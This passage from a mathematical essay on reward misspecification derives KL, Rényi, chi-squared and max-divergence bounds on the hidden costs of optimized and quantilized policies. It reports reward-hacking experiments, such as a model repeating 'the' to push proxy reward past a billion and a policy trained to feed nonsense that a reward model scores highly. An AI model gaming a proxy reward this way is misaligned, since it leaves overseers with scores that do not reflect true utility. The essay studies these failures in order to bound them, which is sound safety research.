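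Together these theorems establish the result in the title, an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the error makes the proxy reward heavy-tailed while true utility is light-tailed, some policies with near-zero KL divergence from the base policy have arbitrarily high proxy reward, but by Theorem 2 their true utility is hardly better than the base policy's.

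Theorem 4 depends heavily on X and V being independent under the base distribution, an assumption that appears in the paper's discussion but not in the theorem's formal statement. The optimal policy weights each action by exp(U/β), which is exp(X/β) times exp(V/β). Under independence, the first factor does not affect the distribution of V, so the policy obtains the same V as if it had optimized V alone. The theorem also needs thinner tails than "light-tailed" suggests. If U has an exponential tail, E_P[exp(U/β)] is infinite for small enough β, so no optimal policy exists.

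Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real reward errors are probably not independent of utility, and that obvious ways to relax the assumption fail. In their counterexample, the utility V is standard normal. The error X is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error therefore averages zero at every value of V and has light tails. But a very high U almost always comes from the error, which is nonzero only when V is mediocre, so selecting for ever higher U leaves V averaging zero. Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues (2023) saw true performance fall as they optimized small reward models, although the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared light-tailed.

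Two further theorems in the paper concern conditioning on U being above a threshold, which is what a quantilizer does. If the error X and true utility V are independent, X is subexponential (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed) and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the mean of V returns to its base value as the threshold rises. A very selective quantilizer then has about the same mean true utility as the base, even though its density ratio w is capped. If X instead has a tail lighter than any exponential, and V has a finite mean and no upper limit, the mean of V grows without limit. Changing the divergence therefore does not remove the problem of heavy-tailed error, though a cap on w limits the average harm that error can do.

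The first and third theorems show that bad policies with low KL exist, but not whether training finds them, a limit the authors stress. Many other kinds of policy also score well, and which one results from optimizing reward minus a KL penalty depends on how training proceeds. The authors think it more likely that reward and KL will both grow, in which case true utility may grow too. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed value, because a policy could then raise its proxy reward by making rare errors more extreme.

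One of their experiments shows that this can happen. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, with a KL target of 0.5 and a reward that included an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". The model first wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it repeated the word excessively, and the proxy reward passed one billion. They note that clipping the reward would have prevented this, and they do not claim that every heavy-tailed reward leads to it.

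### The tails of reward models

Whether the KL penalty can work depends on the tail of the error, which nobody can observe directly, so Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of reward-model scores instead. They tested an OpenAssistant reward model built on Pythia 1.4B and a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, on 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also tested them on 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat, which is closer to a realistic base model.

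The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama text. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to judge. Their tails were heavier than a normal distribution's, and one outlier could indicate a heavy-tailed distribution, but the Hill estimator, a standard measure of tail weight, was consistent with a light tail.

Sampling reveals little about the extreme tail, so the authors also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, against the base model's average of 0.33, and its log-probability under Llama is about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base model and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence could sample from the top 1/630,000 of texts. The search covered a tiny part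 of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so a better one may exist.

These tests are from 2024 and used reward models that are now old, but newer evidence on ordinary text is similar. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, drew 5,000 completions from each of two partial answers that Llama-3.2-1B had written to a competition mathematics problem. They scored the completions with Skywork-Reward-V2, a more recent reward model. The upper tail of the scores closely fitted a normal curve in both samples, although the rest of the distribution was irregular. Zhang and colleagues also say that widely used open reward models appear light-tailed on the kind of prompts they were built for. But a sample of 5,000 is far too small to measure events with a probability of one in a billion, which is where the construction above places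 its extra probability.

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) report tails from light to heavy across 500 prompts, but they define a heavy tail differently. They scale rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy when many responses score near the maximum. A score with a maximum always has a finite exponential moment, so their estimates do not conflict with the others.

Zhang and colleagues made rewards heavy-tailed by raising a small reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their sign. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on these scores and judged it with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose at first and then collapsed as the policy moved further from the reference policy. Under penalties based on Rényi divergences of orders 2 to 10, they rose and mostly levelled off. However, all the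 penalties had the same weight, and Rényi divergence never decreases as its order increases, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty rather than a better-shaped one.

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to attack a Skywork reward model by feeding it token sequences directly, a method that can produce very high scores for nonsense. With a KL penalty, the upper tail of the scores became heavier than normal, and an independent reward model's ratings first rose and then fell. The reassuring results on ordinary text may therefore not hold under optimization pressure. The experiment does not settle whether the KL bound applies, because the bound depends on how probable such sequences are under the base model, and the scores came from a policy trained to find them.

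### The tail of an unmeasured harm

Even if we measured a score's tail perfectly, we would learn little about a harm that the score leaves out. Kwa and colleagues treat a light-tailed U as strong evidence that the error X is light-tailed. They note one exception, which they expect to be unusual, where X and V are both heavy-tailed but cancel in the sum. We should expect this exception when a harm is unmeasured. If the assistant's revenue estimate U ignores the cost of lawsuits, c, then X = c and V = U − c, so c cancels from the sum however heavy its tail is. The estimates could range from 1 to 10 even if the cost of lawsuits had no finite exponential moment.

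To use the KL bound for such a harm, an owner therefore needs evidence other than the scores that its tail is light. A ceiling on the loss would provide this, such as limited liability if the owner counts only losses to the business, but the ceiling has to be low. If the heavy-tailed cost stopped at ten million, the policy with a KL of 0.0128 would have an expected cost of about 2,400. An owner who knew only that ceiling and the base's mean of about 3 would get a bound of about 800,000.

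## Deriving the Rényi and chi-squared bounds that lie between the two

In the previous section, one policy chose plans costing over a million with probability 0.001 and had an expected cost of 3,003. The max-divergence bound on that expected cost is three million, the KL bound is infinite, and the bound from a Rényi divergence of order 4 is about 29,000. The Rényi bound requires knowing more about the cost than its mean, but much less than an exponential moment.

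For any order α above 1 and any non-negative cost,

E_Q[c] ≤ exp(D_α(Q‖P)/p) · (E_P[c^p])^(1/p), where p = α/(α − 1).

The definition of p is equivalent to 1/α + 1/p = 1, so Rényi order α = 4 goes with the cost's moment of order 4/3, α = 2 with the second moment, and α = 1.2 with the sixth. Lowering α relaxes the condition on the policy but requires a higher moment of the cost.

Bégin, Germain and colleagues prove this inequality in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds based on the Rényi Divergence* (2016) and use it to bound the error of randomly chosen predictors. They note that Atar and Merhav had already published an exponential form of it for bounded functions, with a more complicated proof. Ohnishi and Honorio include the inequality in their catalogue and trace it to earlier PAC-Bayesian work. Their formula looks different because they use a different divergence, also denoted D_α, but the policy enters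 both versions only through E_P[w^α].

### The proof from Hölder's inequality

For any non-negative numbers x and y,

xy ≤ x^α/α + y^p/p.

At α = 2, this is xy ≤ (x² + y²)/2. In general, the right side is a weighted average of x^α and y^p, because the weights 1/α and 1/p sum to one. The logarithm is concave, so the log of this average is at least the weighted average of the logs, which is log x + log y.

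Now write ‖w‖_α for (E_P[w^α])^(1/α) and ‖c‖_p for (E_P[c^p])^(1/p). Set x = w/‖w‖_α and y = c/‖c‖_p, so that x^α and y^p both average 1 under P. Averaging the inequality over P gives

E_P[w c] / (‖w‖_α ‖c‖_p) ≤ 1/α + 1/p = 1.

Hölder's inequality gives E_P[w c] ≤ ‖w‖_α ‖c‖_p, and the left side is E_Q[c]. By the definition of the Rényi divergence, E_P[w^α] = exp((α − 1)D_α). Raising both sides to the power 1/α gives ‖w‖_α = exp(D_α/p), which completes the proof.

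*A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* (2025) interprets the factor exp(D_α/p) as the penalty for changing from one distribution to the other. The table shows this factor and the cost factor for the shop's 0.4-quantilizer, whose true expected cost is 3.5.

| α | p | Policy factor ‖w‖_α | Cost factor ‖c‖_p | Bound on E_Q[c] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.44 | 4.64 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 2.71 | 4.8 |
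| 8 | 1.14 | 2.06 | 2.23 | 4.6 |
| ∞ | 1 | 2.50 | 1.90 | 4.75 |

As the order rises, the policy factor grows and the cost factor shrinks. The bound here is lowest at an order of about 8, where it is slightly below the max-divergence bound and less than half the KL bound of 9.7.

Because the factors are separate, an upper bound on the divergence is enough, even if nobody can compute w. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash et al., 2026) uses the inequality this way to study neural networks trained with added noise. P is the distribution of the weights at random initialization, and Q is their distribution at a later time. An argument modelled on the second law of thermodynamics bounds D_α at every time, so moments calculated at initialization bound averages throughout training.

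### The same bound from Donsker–Varadhan

The Rényi bound also follows from the KL bound applied to log c. This second derivation uses an auxiliary distribution R that records where the policy's harm comes from:

R(a) = Q(a)c(a)/E_Q[c].

In the shop, R is 5/7 on the subscriptions and 2/7 on later closing, since they contribute 2.5 and 1.0 of the 3.5. Rearranging the definition and taking logs gives log E_Q[c] = log c(a) − log(R(a)/Q(a)) for every plan that R can pick. Averaging over R then gives an exact expression:

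log E_Q[c] = E_R[log c] − KL(R‖Q).

Next, apply the Donsker–Varadhan inequality with R as the policy, log c as the cost and λ = p. Since exp(p log c) = c^p, this gives

E_R[log c] ≤ (KL(R‖P) + log E_P[c^p])/p.

Substituting this into the exact expression leaves

log E_Q[c] ≤ (1/p) log E_P[c^p] + KL(R‖P)/p − KL(R‖Q).

The last two terms still depend on R, and therefore on the unknown cost. To remove them, we need the formula that van Erven and Harremoës interpret as a trade-off between two KL divergences. For α above 1, and in the notation used here, it is

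(α − 1) D_α(Q‖P) = sup over R of {(α − 1) KL(R‖P) − α KL(R‖Q)}.

The supremum is over all distributions R, so the expression in braces is at most (α − 1)D_α for the R defined above. Dividing by α gives KL(R‖P)/p − KL(R‖Q) ≤ D_α/p. Substituting this into the inequality for log E_Q[c] and exponentiating gives the Rényi bound again.

The two-KL formula rests on an identity that, according to van Erven and Harremoës, Csiszár had used earlier. Let P_α be the distribution proportional to P·w^α. When the divergences are finite, writing out the logarithms gives

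α KL(R‖Q) − (α − 1) KL(R‖P) = KL(R‖P_α) − (α − 1) D_α(Q‖P).

KL(R‖P_α) is never negative, so the expression in braces never exceeds (α − 1)D_α. It reaches that value at R = P_α.

This longer derivation shows where the bound loses accuracy. At α = 2 in the shop, the log of the bound exceeds the log of the true cost by 0.65. The Donsker–Varadhan step accounts for 0.14 of this, and replacing the two KL terms with D_2/2 accounts for the other 0.51.

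Both ingredients are standard. *Sibson α-Mutual Information and Its Variational Representations* (2024) presents both and calls the two-KL formula well known. *A Variational Characterization of Rényi Divergences* (2017) uses the same formula to derive a result of Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis about averages of exponentials. Substituting c = exp((α − 1)g) turns the Rényi bound into the inequality in their result.

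### The limits at either end

As α grows, p falls to 1 and D_α rises to the max-divergence. If the cost has a finite moment of some order above 1, then ‖c‖_p falls to E_P[c], and the bound becomes

E_Q[c] ≤ exp(D_∞(Q‖P)) · E_P[c],

which is E_P[c]/q for a quantilizer. If no moment above the mean is finite, the Rényi bound is infinite at every finite α, but the max-divergence bound still holds by its own two-line proof.

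Letting α fall to 1 does not by itself give a useful bound. If D_α stays finite, the policy factor tends to 1, but p grows without limit and ‖c‖_p tends to the largest cost possible under the base. The bound then reduces to the fact that the policy's average cost cannot exceed that maximum.

To recover the KL bound, we apply the inequality to exp(λc/p) instead of c, for some positive λ:

E_Q[exp(λc/p)] ≤ exp(D_α/p) · (E_P[exp(λc)])^(1/p).

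By Jensen's inequality, the left side is at least exp(λE_Q[c]/p). Taking logs and multiplying by p gives

λE_Q[c] ≤ D_α(Q‖P) + log E_P[exp(λc)].

The order α now appears only in the divergence. Letting α decrease to 1 replaces D_α with KL, and dividing by λ gives the KL bound. D_α is never smaller than KL, so the usual KL bound is at least as tight. Bégin and colleagues derive the version with D_α, but for this reason they don't use it.

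The last limit requires D_α to be finite at some order above 1. This fails in an example from Van Erven and Harremoës, where the base is a standard normal distribution and the policy has the heavier-tailed density exp(−2|x|). KL is about 0.17, but D_α is infinite for every α above 1. The KL bound still holds for this policy, by the direct proofs in the previous section, but the Rényi and max-divergence bounds are infinite.

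### Order 2 and the chi-squared bounds

At α = 2, both factors involve ordinary second moments. Since w averages 1 under P, expanding the square in χ² = E_P[(w − 1)²] gives E_P[w²] = 1 + χ². This is why D_2 equals log(1 + χ²), and the Rényi bound becomes

E_Q[c] ≤ √((1 + χ²) · E_P[c²]).

Ohnishi and Honorio credit this form to Honorio and Jaakkola (2014). For the shop's 0.4-quantilizer, χ² is 1.083 and E_P[c²] is 21.5, which gives the 6.7 in the table.

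This bound does badly when the policy is close to the base. Even if the policy were identical to the base, so that χ² = 0, the bound would be √21.5, or about 4.6, although the expected cost would be 1.9. Subtracting the mean of each factor before multiplying fixes this:

E_Q[c] − E_P[c] = E_P[(w − 1)(c − E_P[c])].

The right side is the covariance of w and c. Hölder's inequality at α = 2, better known as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, limits its size:

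|E_Q[c] − E_P[c]| ≤ √(χ² · Var_P(c)).

Statisticians call this the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins inequality. In the shop, the variance of the cost under P is 17.89, so the bound on E_Q[c] is 1.9 + 4.4 = 6.3. The cost may also be negative, as when the discount week earns goodwill. The mean cost under P is then zero, and the centred bound is 5.7, while the true value of E_Q[c] is 3.5.

For a non-negative cost, the centred bound is never worse than the second-moment bound. With m for the mean and v for the variance, this claim is

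m + √(χ²v) ≤ √((1 + χ²)(m² + v)),

which is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality for the pairs (1, χ) and (m, √v).

For a quantilizer without a straddling plan, χ² = 1/q − 1, and the centred bound is

E_Q[c] ≤ m + √v · √((1 − q)/q).

The centred bound is tighter than m/q whenever the standard deviation of the cost is less than √((1 − q)/q) times the mean. At q = 0.01, this multiple is about 9.95. The exponential cost, whose mean and standard deviation are both 3, then has a centred bound of about 33, compared with 300 from m/q.

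For small departures from the base, χ² is approximately twice the KL divergence. The centred bound then has almost the same form as the sub-Gaussian bound E_P[c] + σ√(2 KL), with the actual standard deviation in place of σ. Unlike the sub-Gaussian bound, it does not require a finite exponential moment.

Ohnishi and Honorio also give a bound that adds the divergence instead of multiplying by it:

E_Q[c] ≤ E_P[c] + χ² + Var_P(c)/4.

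This version follows from the centred bound because √(χ² · Var_P(c)) is at most χ² + Var_P(c)/4. In the shop, it gives 7.5 with harm in thousands of dollars, but about 4.5 million dollars with the same harm in dollars, because the variance grows by a factor of a million. It is therefore best to first choose the scale that makes the bound smallest, which recovers the centred bound.

Ohnishi and Honorio extend the centred bound to every order above 1:

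|E_Q[c] − E_P[c]| ≤ (E_P[|w − 1|^α])^(1/α) · (E_P[|c − E_P[c]|^p])^(1/p).

If c is 1 when an event occurs and 0 otherwise, the order-2 version bounds the event's probability. The same bound appears in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026).

### The worst cost for a given moment

If the p-th moment is all we know about the cost, no bound can be lower than the Rényi bound. Over all non-negative costs with ‖c‖_p ≤ 1,

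sup E_Q[c] = ‖w‖_α = exp(D_α(Q‖P)/p).

Hölder's inequality shows that the supremum is no larger. To see that it is no smaller, when D_α is finite, take

c* = w^(α−1) / ‖w‖_α^(α−1).

Since (α − 1)p = α, the average of (c*)^p is E_P[w^α]/‖w‖_α^α = 1. The policy's expected cost is E_P[w c*] = E_P[w^α]/‖w‖_α^(α−1) = ‖w‖_α.

At α = 2, the worst cost is proportional to w. For the shop's 0.4-quantilizer, it would be 8.0 for the subscriptions and the bundles, 5.4 for later closing and zero for the other plans. This cost has the same second moment as the true cost, 21.5, but it would raise the policy's expected cost from 3.5 to 6.7.

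This duality is also a way to define the divergence. *Cumulant GAN* (2020) proves a logarithmic form of it, using bounded functions f:

D_α(Q‖P)/α = sup over f of {log E_Q[exp((α − 1)f)]/(α − 1) − log E_P[exp(αf)]/α}.

*Variational Representations and Neural Network Estimation of Rényi Divergences* (2020) also proves a version. Both papers define their Rényi divergence as D_α/α, so a value from their formulas must be multiplied by α before it is used in the bound here.

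If the cost's p-th moment is infinite, a limit on D_α gives no guarantee. To see this, let v_n be min(c, n)^(p − 1), scaled so that ‖v_n‖_α = 1. Then E_P[v_n c] is at least the p-norm of min(c, n), which grows without limit as n does. For a small positive ε, a policy with density ratio w = 1 + ε(v_n − E_P[v_n]) has ‖w‖_α at most 1 + ε, so its divergence is close to zero, but its expected cost also grows without limit.

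### The heavy-tailed cost

The cost with P(c > t) = t^(−1.5) has a finite p-th moment only for p below 1.5, so α must exceed 3. The policies for which the KL bound failed in the previous section show why. They raise the probability of a cost above t to 1,000/t, which makes E_P[w^α] approximately 1 + 1,000^α · t^((α−3)/2).

| Threshold t | KL | D_2 | D_3 | D_4 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
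| One million | 0.013 | 6.9 | 10.4 | 11.5 | 3,003 |
| One billion | 0.000016 | 3.5 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 3,003 |
| One trillion | 0.00000002 | 0.7 | 10.4 | 13.8 | 3,003 |

As the threshold rises, the damage stays the same, but the divergence tends to zero at orders below 3 and grows at orders above 3. A limit on the divergence of order 3 does not bound the harm, because the cost's moment of order 1.5 is infinite and a policy that spreads its extra probability over many thresholds can still do unlimited harm. For the policy in the first row, E_P[w⁴] is about 10¹⁵, so the policy factor is (10¹⁵)^(1/4), or about 5,600. The cost's moment of order 4/3 is 1.5/(1.5 − 4/3) = 9, so the cost factor is 9^(3/4), or about 5.2. Their product is the 29,000 quoted at the start of the section.

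This cost is unbounded, but the right side of the inequality from Bégin and colleagues is still finite at every order above 3. Their remark that the inequality is not interesting for unbounded functions, because its right side is infinite, is therefore too strong.

For a quantilizer without a straddling plan, D_α is log(1/q) at every order, and the Rényi bound simplifies to

E_Q[c] ≤ (E_P[c^p]/q)^(1/p).

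This case has a shorter proof. Jensen's inequality gives (E_Q[c])^p ≤ E_Q[c^p], and applying the quantilizer's simple bound to c^p gives E_Q[c^p] ≤ E_P[c^p]/q. At q = 0.01 and α = 4, the resulting bound on E_Q[c] is (9/0.01)^(3/4) = 900^(3/4), or about 164, compared with 300 from the mean alone.

The table gives the bound at other orders, for this cost and for the exponential cost with the same mean of 3.

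| α | p | Heavy-tailed cost | Exponential cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | 300 | 300 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 213 | 198 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 164 | 108 |
| 3.1 | 1.48 | 375 | 81 |
| 2 | 2 | infinite | 42 |
| 1.2 | 6 | infinite | 19.3 |

Knowing a higher moment tightens the guarantee, but only up to a point. For the heavy-tailed cost, the best Rényi order is about 4.3, which gives a bound of 163. At order 3.1, the required moment is so large that the bound is worse than the one from the mean. The centred version at order 4 gives about 146. All of these bounds exceed 65, the mean cost of the worst hundredth of plans, because a moment does not determine the distribution. A cost of 164 on every plan the quantilizer keeps, and zero on the rest, would have the same moment of order 4/3. Its mean under the base distribution would be 1.64, so also knowing that the mean is at most 3 would not lower the bound.

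The advantage over the mean also depends on q. With the moment of order 4/3, the heavy-tailed bound is 29 at q = 0.1, hardly better than the simple bound of 30. At q = 0.001, the heavy-tailed bound is 924 and the simple bound is 3,000.

For the one-in-a-million catastrophe, using higher moments of the cost makes the bound looser. All the moments are equal, so at q = 0.01 the bound is (1/10,000)^(1/p), which is one in ten thousand for the mean (p = 1), one in a thousand for p = 4/3 and one in a hundred for p = 2.

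The bound in the last row of the table is lower than 22.9, the KL bound for the exponential cost. For a quantilizer without a straddling plan, the best bound from whole-number moments is never worse than the KL bound. Let B be the lowest of these moment bounds, so that E_P[c^k]/q ≥ B^k for every whole number k ≥ 1. Expanding exp(λc) as a power series and applying this inequality to each term gives E_P[exp(λc)]/q ≥ exp(λB). Taking logs and dividing by λ shows that the KL bound is at least B for every λ.

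Bégin and colleagues observed a similar advantage in an experiment with majority votes that classified mushrooms. They compared the Rényi and KL bounds using weak voters, such as shallow decision trees, and stronger ones. A Rényi order of 1.1 worked nearly as well as any other. With weak voters, the change-of-measure step was significantly tighter for Rényi than for KL. Later steps in the proof, which account for the randomness of the training sample, removed most of this gain, so the final Rényi bounds were only slightly tighter.

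## Stating what is known about the cost and picking the bound

Anyone who states a cost guarantee has to answer four questions, in this order: whether the cost can be negative, whether it has a ceiling, which of its moments under the base distribution P are known, and what evidence supports those answers. The sign comes first because a mistake about it can make the guarantee false, whereas overlooking a ceiling only makes the guarantee looser.

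The table lists the bound that each state of knowledge allows. The letter m stands for the base's mean cost, E_P[c].

| Knowledge of the cost | Measure of the policy | Bound on E_Q[c] |
|---|---|---|
| A limit on m, with harms and benefits both unlimited | any | none, unless Q = P |
| Mean absolute cost at most k | max-divergence | k · exp(D_∞) |
| Never below a floor ℓ, and m | max-divergence | ℓ + (m − ℓ) · exp(D_∞) |
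| The whole distribution of costs under P | max-divergence | mean of the worst fraction exp(−D_∞) |
| Never negative, and the moment of order p | Rényi, α = p/(p − 1) | exp(D_α/p) · (E_P[c^p])^(1/p) |
| m and the variance v | chi-squared | m + √(χ²v) |
| m and a sub-Gaussian parameter σ | KL | m + σ√(2 KL) |
| Between 0 and B, and m | any of these | B times the limit for an event of probability m/B |

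For a quantilizer, exp(D_∞) is at most 1/q, χ² is at most 1/q − 1, and KL is at most log(1/q). If several rows apply to the same cost, all their bounds hold, and the owner can use the smallest.

### Costs that can be negative

A score that leaves out harms may leave out benefits too. Suppose the owner of the shop knows only that hidden harm minus hidden benefit averages at most k under the base. Then no policy except the base itself has any guarantee, as Carey proves by construction. Any other policy makes some action a₁ likelier than the base does and some action a₂ less likely. Let a₁ cost x/P(a₁), let a₂ bring a benefit of x/P(a₂), and let everything else cost nothing. Under the base the two cancel, but under the policy

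E_Q[c] = x · (w(a₁) − w(a₂)),

which is positive and grows without limit as x does.

The shop's 0.4-quantilizer has w = 2.5 for the subscriptions and w = 0 for the discount week. If the subscriptions did 20 million dollars of harm and the discount week 3.3 million dollars of good, the base would average zero and the quantilizer would lose 2.5 million dollars on average. Staying closer to the base does not bound the loss, because a policy that makes one plan 1 percent more likely and another 1 percent less likely loses 0.02x, and x can be arbitrarily large.

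Carey finds the policy with the best guaranteed performance, meaning score minus hidden cost in the worst case, under three assumptions about the hidden cost. In each case he also assumes that the base's mean hidden cost is at most k, and calls such a base "k-adequate". He reasons that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions, but then has to demonstrate it.

In the first case hidden harm is unlimited, but no action has a hidden benefit above b. Then c + b is never negative, so the quantilizer's simple bound applies to it:

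E_Q[c] ≤ (k + b)/q − b.

Carey presents this as a slight extension of Taylor's guarantee, which is the case b = 0. He also shows that no policy can improve on the quantilizers here. The worst case again concentrates the cost on the action with the largest density ratio, but every other action now brings the full benefit b.

When the discount week earns goodwill worth 5.33, the average cost under the base distribution is zero and b = 5.33. The bound for the 0.4-quantilizer is then 8.0, while its actual expected cost is 3.5. The same formula applies to costs with a floor above zero, with b negative. The heavy-tailed cost from the earlier sections is always at least 1 and averages 3, so b = −1, and at q = 0.01 the bound falls from 300 to 1 + 2/0.01 = 201.

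In the second case hidden harm cannot exceed B, but hidden benefits are unlimited. The maximizer then has a guaranteed performance of max U − B, and the base has E_P[U] − k. No policy can guarantee more than the larger of these. (Carey's theorem, as he words it, puts every policy at or below both figures, which cannot be right when they differ. His proof supports the version with the larger one.)

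With B = 20 and k = 1.9, the shop's maximizer is guaranteed at least 10 − 20 = −10, and the base at least 4.15 − 1.9 = 2.25. The 0.4-quantilizer is guaranteed only 6.375 − 20, or about −13.6. It never picks the discount week or the new paint, so if those two plans each had a hidden benefit of 16.2, the other three could each have a hidden cost of 20 while the base's hidden cost still averaged 1.9. The quantilizer's 1/q bound requires a limit on hidden benefits, which a limit on harm does not provide.

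The third case has no limit in either direction. By the construction above, only the base has a guarantee, again E_P[U] − k.

An owner can always get the 1/q bound back by counting harms without subtracting benefits. If the mean absolute cost is at most k, then

E_Q[c] ≤ E_Q[|c|] ≤ E_P[|c|]/q ≤ k/q.

Setting every benefit to zero and counting only the harms gives an even tighter bound. In the goodwill version of the shop, the mean absolute cost is 3.2 and the mean harm is 1.6, so at q = 0.4 the bounds are 8.0 and 4.0. The owner needs to know more to use the tighter bound, because a shop's accounts may show that ordinary advice did no net damage without showing how much damage and good made up the total.

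Both totals may be enormous, as in the case that worried Taylor, where ordinary actions have very good or very bad effects through long chains of consequences that a capable system could predict. Suppose every ordinary plan were equally likely to do $1,000,000 of hidden harm or $1,000,000 of hidden good. The net mean would be zero, but the mean harm would be $500,000, and a 0.5-quantilizer might pick a harmful plan every time. The bound of $500,000/0.5 = $1,000,000 would be correct but useless. So meeting the sign condition is partly a matter of how costs are counted, and the substantive question is whether gross harm under the base is small.

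### Events and costs with a ceiling

A catastrophe that either happens or doesn't is the simplest cost with a ceiling. Liu and colleagues derive limits on its probability by replacing each action with a yes-or-no answer to whether the event A happens. By the data-processing inequality, this replacement cannot increase the divergence, so the divergence between the two pairs of probabilities is at most the divergence between the policy and the base. In the present notation, their results include:

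- Chi-squared: Q(A) ≤ P(A) + √(P(A)(1 − P(A))χ²).
- Rényi: Q(A)^α P(A)^(1−α) + (1 − Q(A))^α (1 − P(A))^(1−α) ≤ exp((α − 1)D_α).
- KL: Q(A) log(Q(A)/P(A)) + (1 − Q(A)) log((1 − Q(A))/(1 − P(A))) ≤ KL(Q‖P).
- Hockey-stick: Q(A) ≤ γP(A) + E_P[max(0, w − γ)], for any γ.

They write the KL limit in its Donsker–Varadhan form, which is equivalent when λ is optimal. The last term of the fourth inequality is the hockey-stick divergence, named after the shape of the function max(0, w − γ). If γ is the largest value of w, this term is zero and the inequality becomes the max-divergence bound. A smaller γ suits policies with very large ratios on very few actions. For example, if a policy follows the base 90% of the time and otherwise picks the single best plan, which has a probability of one in a billion under the base, the largest ratio is about 100 million. With γ = 0.9, the inequality gives Q(A) ≤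 0.9 P(A) + 0.1, which can hardly be improved when the best plan might itself be the catastrophe.

Liu and colleagues show that their method gives the tightest bound on Q(A) that can be derived from P(A) and a divergence. For example, a policy can reach the KL bound by raising the probability of A while leaving the relative probabilities of actions unchanged within A and outside it.

The same limits hold for any cost between 0 and B. Suppose we choose action a and then toss a coin that lands heads with probability c(a)/B. The chance of heads is E_P[c]/B under the base and E_Q[c]/B under the policy. The data-processing inequality also covers random processing, so these probabilities can replace P(A) and Q(A).

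This can make a large difference when the mean is far below the ceiling. For the heavy-tailed cost with a maximum of ten million and the policy with a KL of 0.0128, the square-root formula gave a bound of about 800,000. With E_P[c]/B = 3 × 10⁻⁷, the KL inequality for events bounds the same ratio under the policy at about 0.0017, so the expected cost is at most about 17,000. The actual expected cost is 2,400.

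### One catastrophe, several bounds

Without a straddling plan, a 0.01-quantilizer's divergence from the base is log 100, or 4.6 nats, at every order. Yet for a catastrophe with a base probability of one in a million, the bounds on its probability under the quantilizer range over a factor of almost 4,000.

| Divergence | Limit on the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Max-divergence | 0.0001 |
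| Rényi, order 4 | 0.001 |
| Chi-squared (Rényi, order 2) | 0.01 |
| Rényi, order 1.1 | 0.25 |
| KL | 0.38 |

The KL figure is so high because it has to cover every policy with a KL divergence of 4.6. One such policy causes the catastrophe 38 percent of the time and otherwise follows the base:

0.38 × log(0.38/10⁻⁶) + 0.62 × log 0.62 ≈ 4.6.

This policy makes the catastrophe 380,000 times as likely as the base does, whereas the quantilizer's cap is 100 times.

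Making the catastrophe rarer under the base distribution hardly lowers the KL limit. A slightly looser form of this limit, which is easier to work out by hand, is (KL + log 2)/log(1/P(A)), which falls only in inverse proportion to log(1/P(A)). If the catastrophe had a base probability of one in a billion, a thousand times lower, the KL limit would still be 0.25, while the max-divergence limit would fall by a factor of a thousand.

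One can also fix the acceptable risk and ask how far a policy may move from the base. With the base probability still at one in a million, the budgets in nats are:

| Acceptable risk | Max-divergence | D_2 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 4.6 | 0.0098 | 0.00036 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.69 | 0.0059 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 0.082 |

To hold the risk to 0.001, an owner can allow 6.9 nats of max-divergence, 0.69 of D_2 or about 0.006 of KL. For a quantilizer, these limits correspond to q = 0.001, q = 0.50 and q = 0.994. An owner who used the KL limit would discard only the lowest-scoring 0.6 percent of plans and gain almost nothing.

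The ranking reverses for a cost that hardly varies under the base. Suppose the hidden harm is wear on the staff, and ordinary plans all cause about the same amount, with a mean of 10 and a sub-Gaussian parameter σ of 1. For the same 0.01-quantilizer, the KL bound is

10 + √(2 × 4.6) ≈ 13,

and the 1/q bound is 1,000. The chi-squared bound, with a variance of 1, is about 20. Knowing σ excludes the worst case behind the 1/q bound, a cost of 1,000 on every plan that the quantilizer keeps and zero on the rest.

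The max-divergence bound is best for a rare catastrophe, and for any non-negative cost when the owner knows only its mean, provided that the policy has a cap on w. The KL bound is best for a cost that stays close to its mean under the base. The chi-squared bound is best when the variance is small but the tail is too heavy for an exponential moment. If the variance is infinite, a Rényi order above 2 may still work, as order 4 did for the heavy-tailed cost.

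Many real harms have both a routine part and a catastrophic part. Since expectations add, an owner can bound each part with the inequality that suits it. Suppose the wear on the staff is as above and there is also a catastrophe that costs 100,000 with base probability one in a million. The total has a mean of 10.1, so the 1/q bound on it is 1,010. If the owner bounds the parts separately, KL limits the routine part to 13 and the max-divergence limits the catastrophe to 0.0001 × 100,000 = 10, for a total of 23. Using KL for the catastrophe as well would give a bound of about 38,000.

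### Estimating the base's cost from a record

All of these bounds start from some figure for the base, and for a catastrophe the evidence is usually that it hasn't happened yet. If A has probability P(A) in each of n independent trials, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − P(A))^n. Setting this equal to a small error probability δ gives the exact upper confidence limit, which *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for adverse events in small medical trials:

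P(A) ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n).

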